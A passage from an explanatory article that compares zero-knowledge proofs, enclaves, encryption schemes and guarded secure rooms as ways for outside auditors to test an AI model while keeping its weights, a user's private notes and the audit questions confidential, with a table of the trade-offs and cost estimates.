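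In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights, runs the model, and produces a proof that those weights gave this answer to this prompt. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. This would prevent a developer from testing one model and serving another undetected, and it would not depend on Intel's, AMD's or NVIDIA's keys.

To run the model and produce the proof, the developer needs the woman's notes and the auditor's question in readable form. The woman could produce the proof herself only if she had the weights. On its own, the method therefore protects only the weights, and the parties would need to add another method to protect the notes and the question.

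Zero-knowledge proofs are also slow to produce. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, *zkLLM*, could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Later systems may be faster, but at that rate 200,000 answers would take up to 5.7 years on one machine. A developer could instead prove 300 answers in about 75 hours. The auditor would choose them at random from questions about invented users. This spot check would complement an enclave, because a host with a stolen attestation key could forge the enclave's report but couldn't produce a valid proof for the wrong weights.

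### Putting people in a room

The last alternative needs no new technology. The developer puts an offline computer in a guarded room, and vetted auditors test the model there. They leave their phones outside, and the developer checks whatever they take out. Trask and colleagues say that outsiders with direct access to frontier weights tend to have a close relationship with the developer, such as employment. A secure room gives auditors similar access for a few days or weeks.

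The model runs at full speed in the room, and the auditors can use any tool they like. They can read failed answers, follow up a surprising result and change their plans partway through, none of which is easy in an enclave that runs only an agreed program.

| Method | Speed for a large model | What stays hidden | Whom the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with GPUs | A few per cent slower if well tuned, sometimes half speed | Weights, notes and questions | Chip makers and whoever can reach the machine |
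| Homomorphic encryption | Impractical | Notes and questions from the developer | Whoever controls the decryption key, and the developer to use the right weights |
| Multi-party computation | Very slow | All three secrets from each server | Enough of the servers not to collude |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes or longer per answer | Weights from the auditor and the user | The developer with the notes and questions |
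| Secure room | Full speed | Weights from everyone outside | The auditors, and the developer's staff and equipment |

For protecting weights, a secure room may be better than an enclave. Nobody can memorise 744 GB of weights, and guards can stop people from taking a disk out. The auditors' questions are less safe, because they end up on the developer's computer. The auditors could wipe or destroy the disks afterwards, but they would have to trust that the computer had no hidden way to store or send data.

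The room protects the woman's notes least, because anyone who reads them can remember a diagnosis, and a search at the door can't detect that. A confidentiality agreement might deter an auditor from repeating it, but the woman would still have to let strangers read about the worst months of her year. If the computer ran only an approved program on the notes and hid them from the auditors, she would need a way to check that program, which attestation provides.

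The room's costs are mostly wages. Two auditors working for 20 days spend 40 person-days, not counting travel, security vetting and the developer's staff. Another test takes much of that time again, whereas an enclave can repeat an approved program overnight. But people must first write and review that program, so the room might be cheaper for a single test.

A secure room and an enclave suit different parts of the same audit. Auditors in a secure room could explore the model with invented users, find the weaknesses that matter and choose the prompts. An enclave could then run those prompts on real volunteers' notes without auditors needing to read them.
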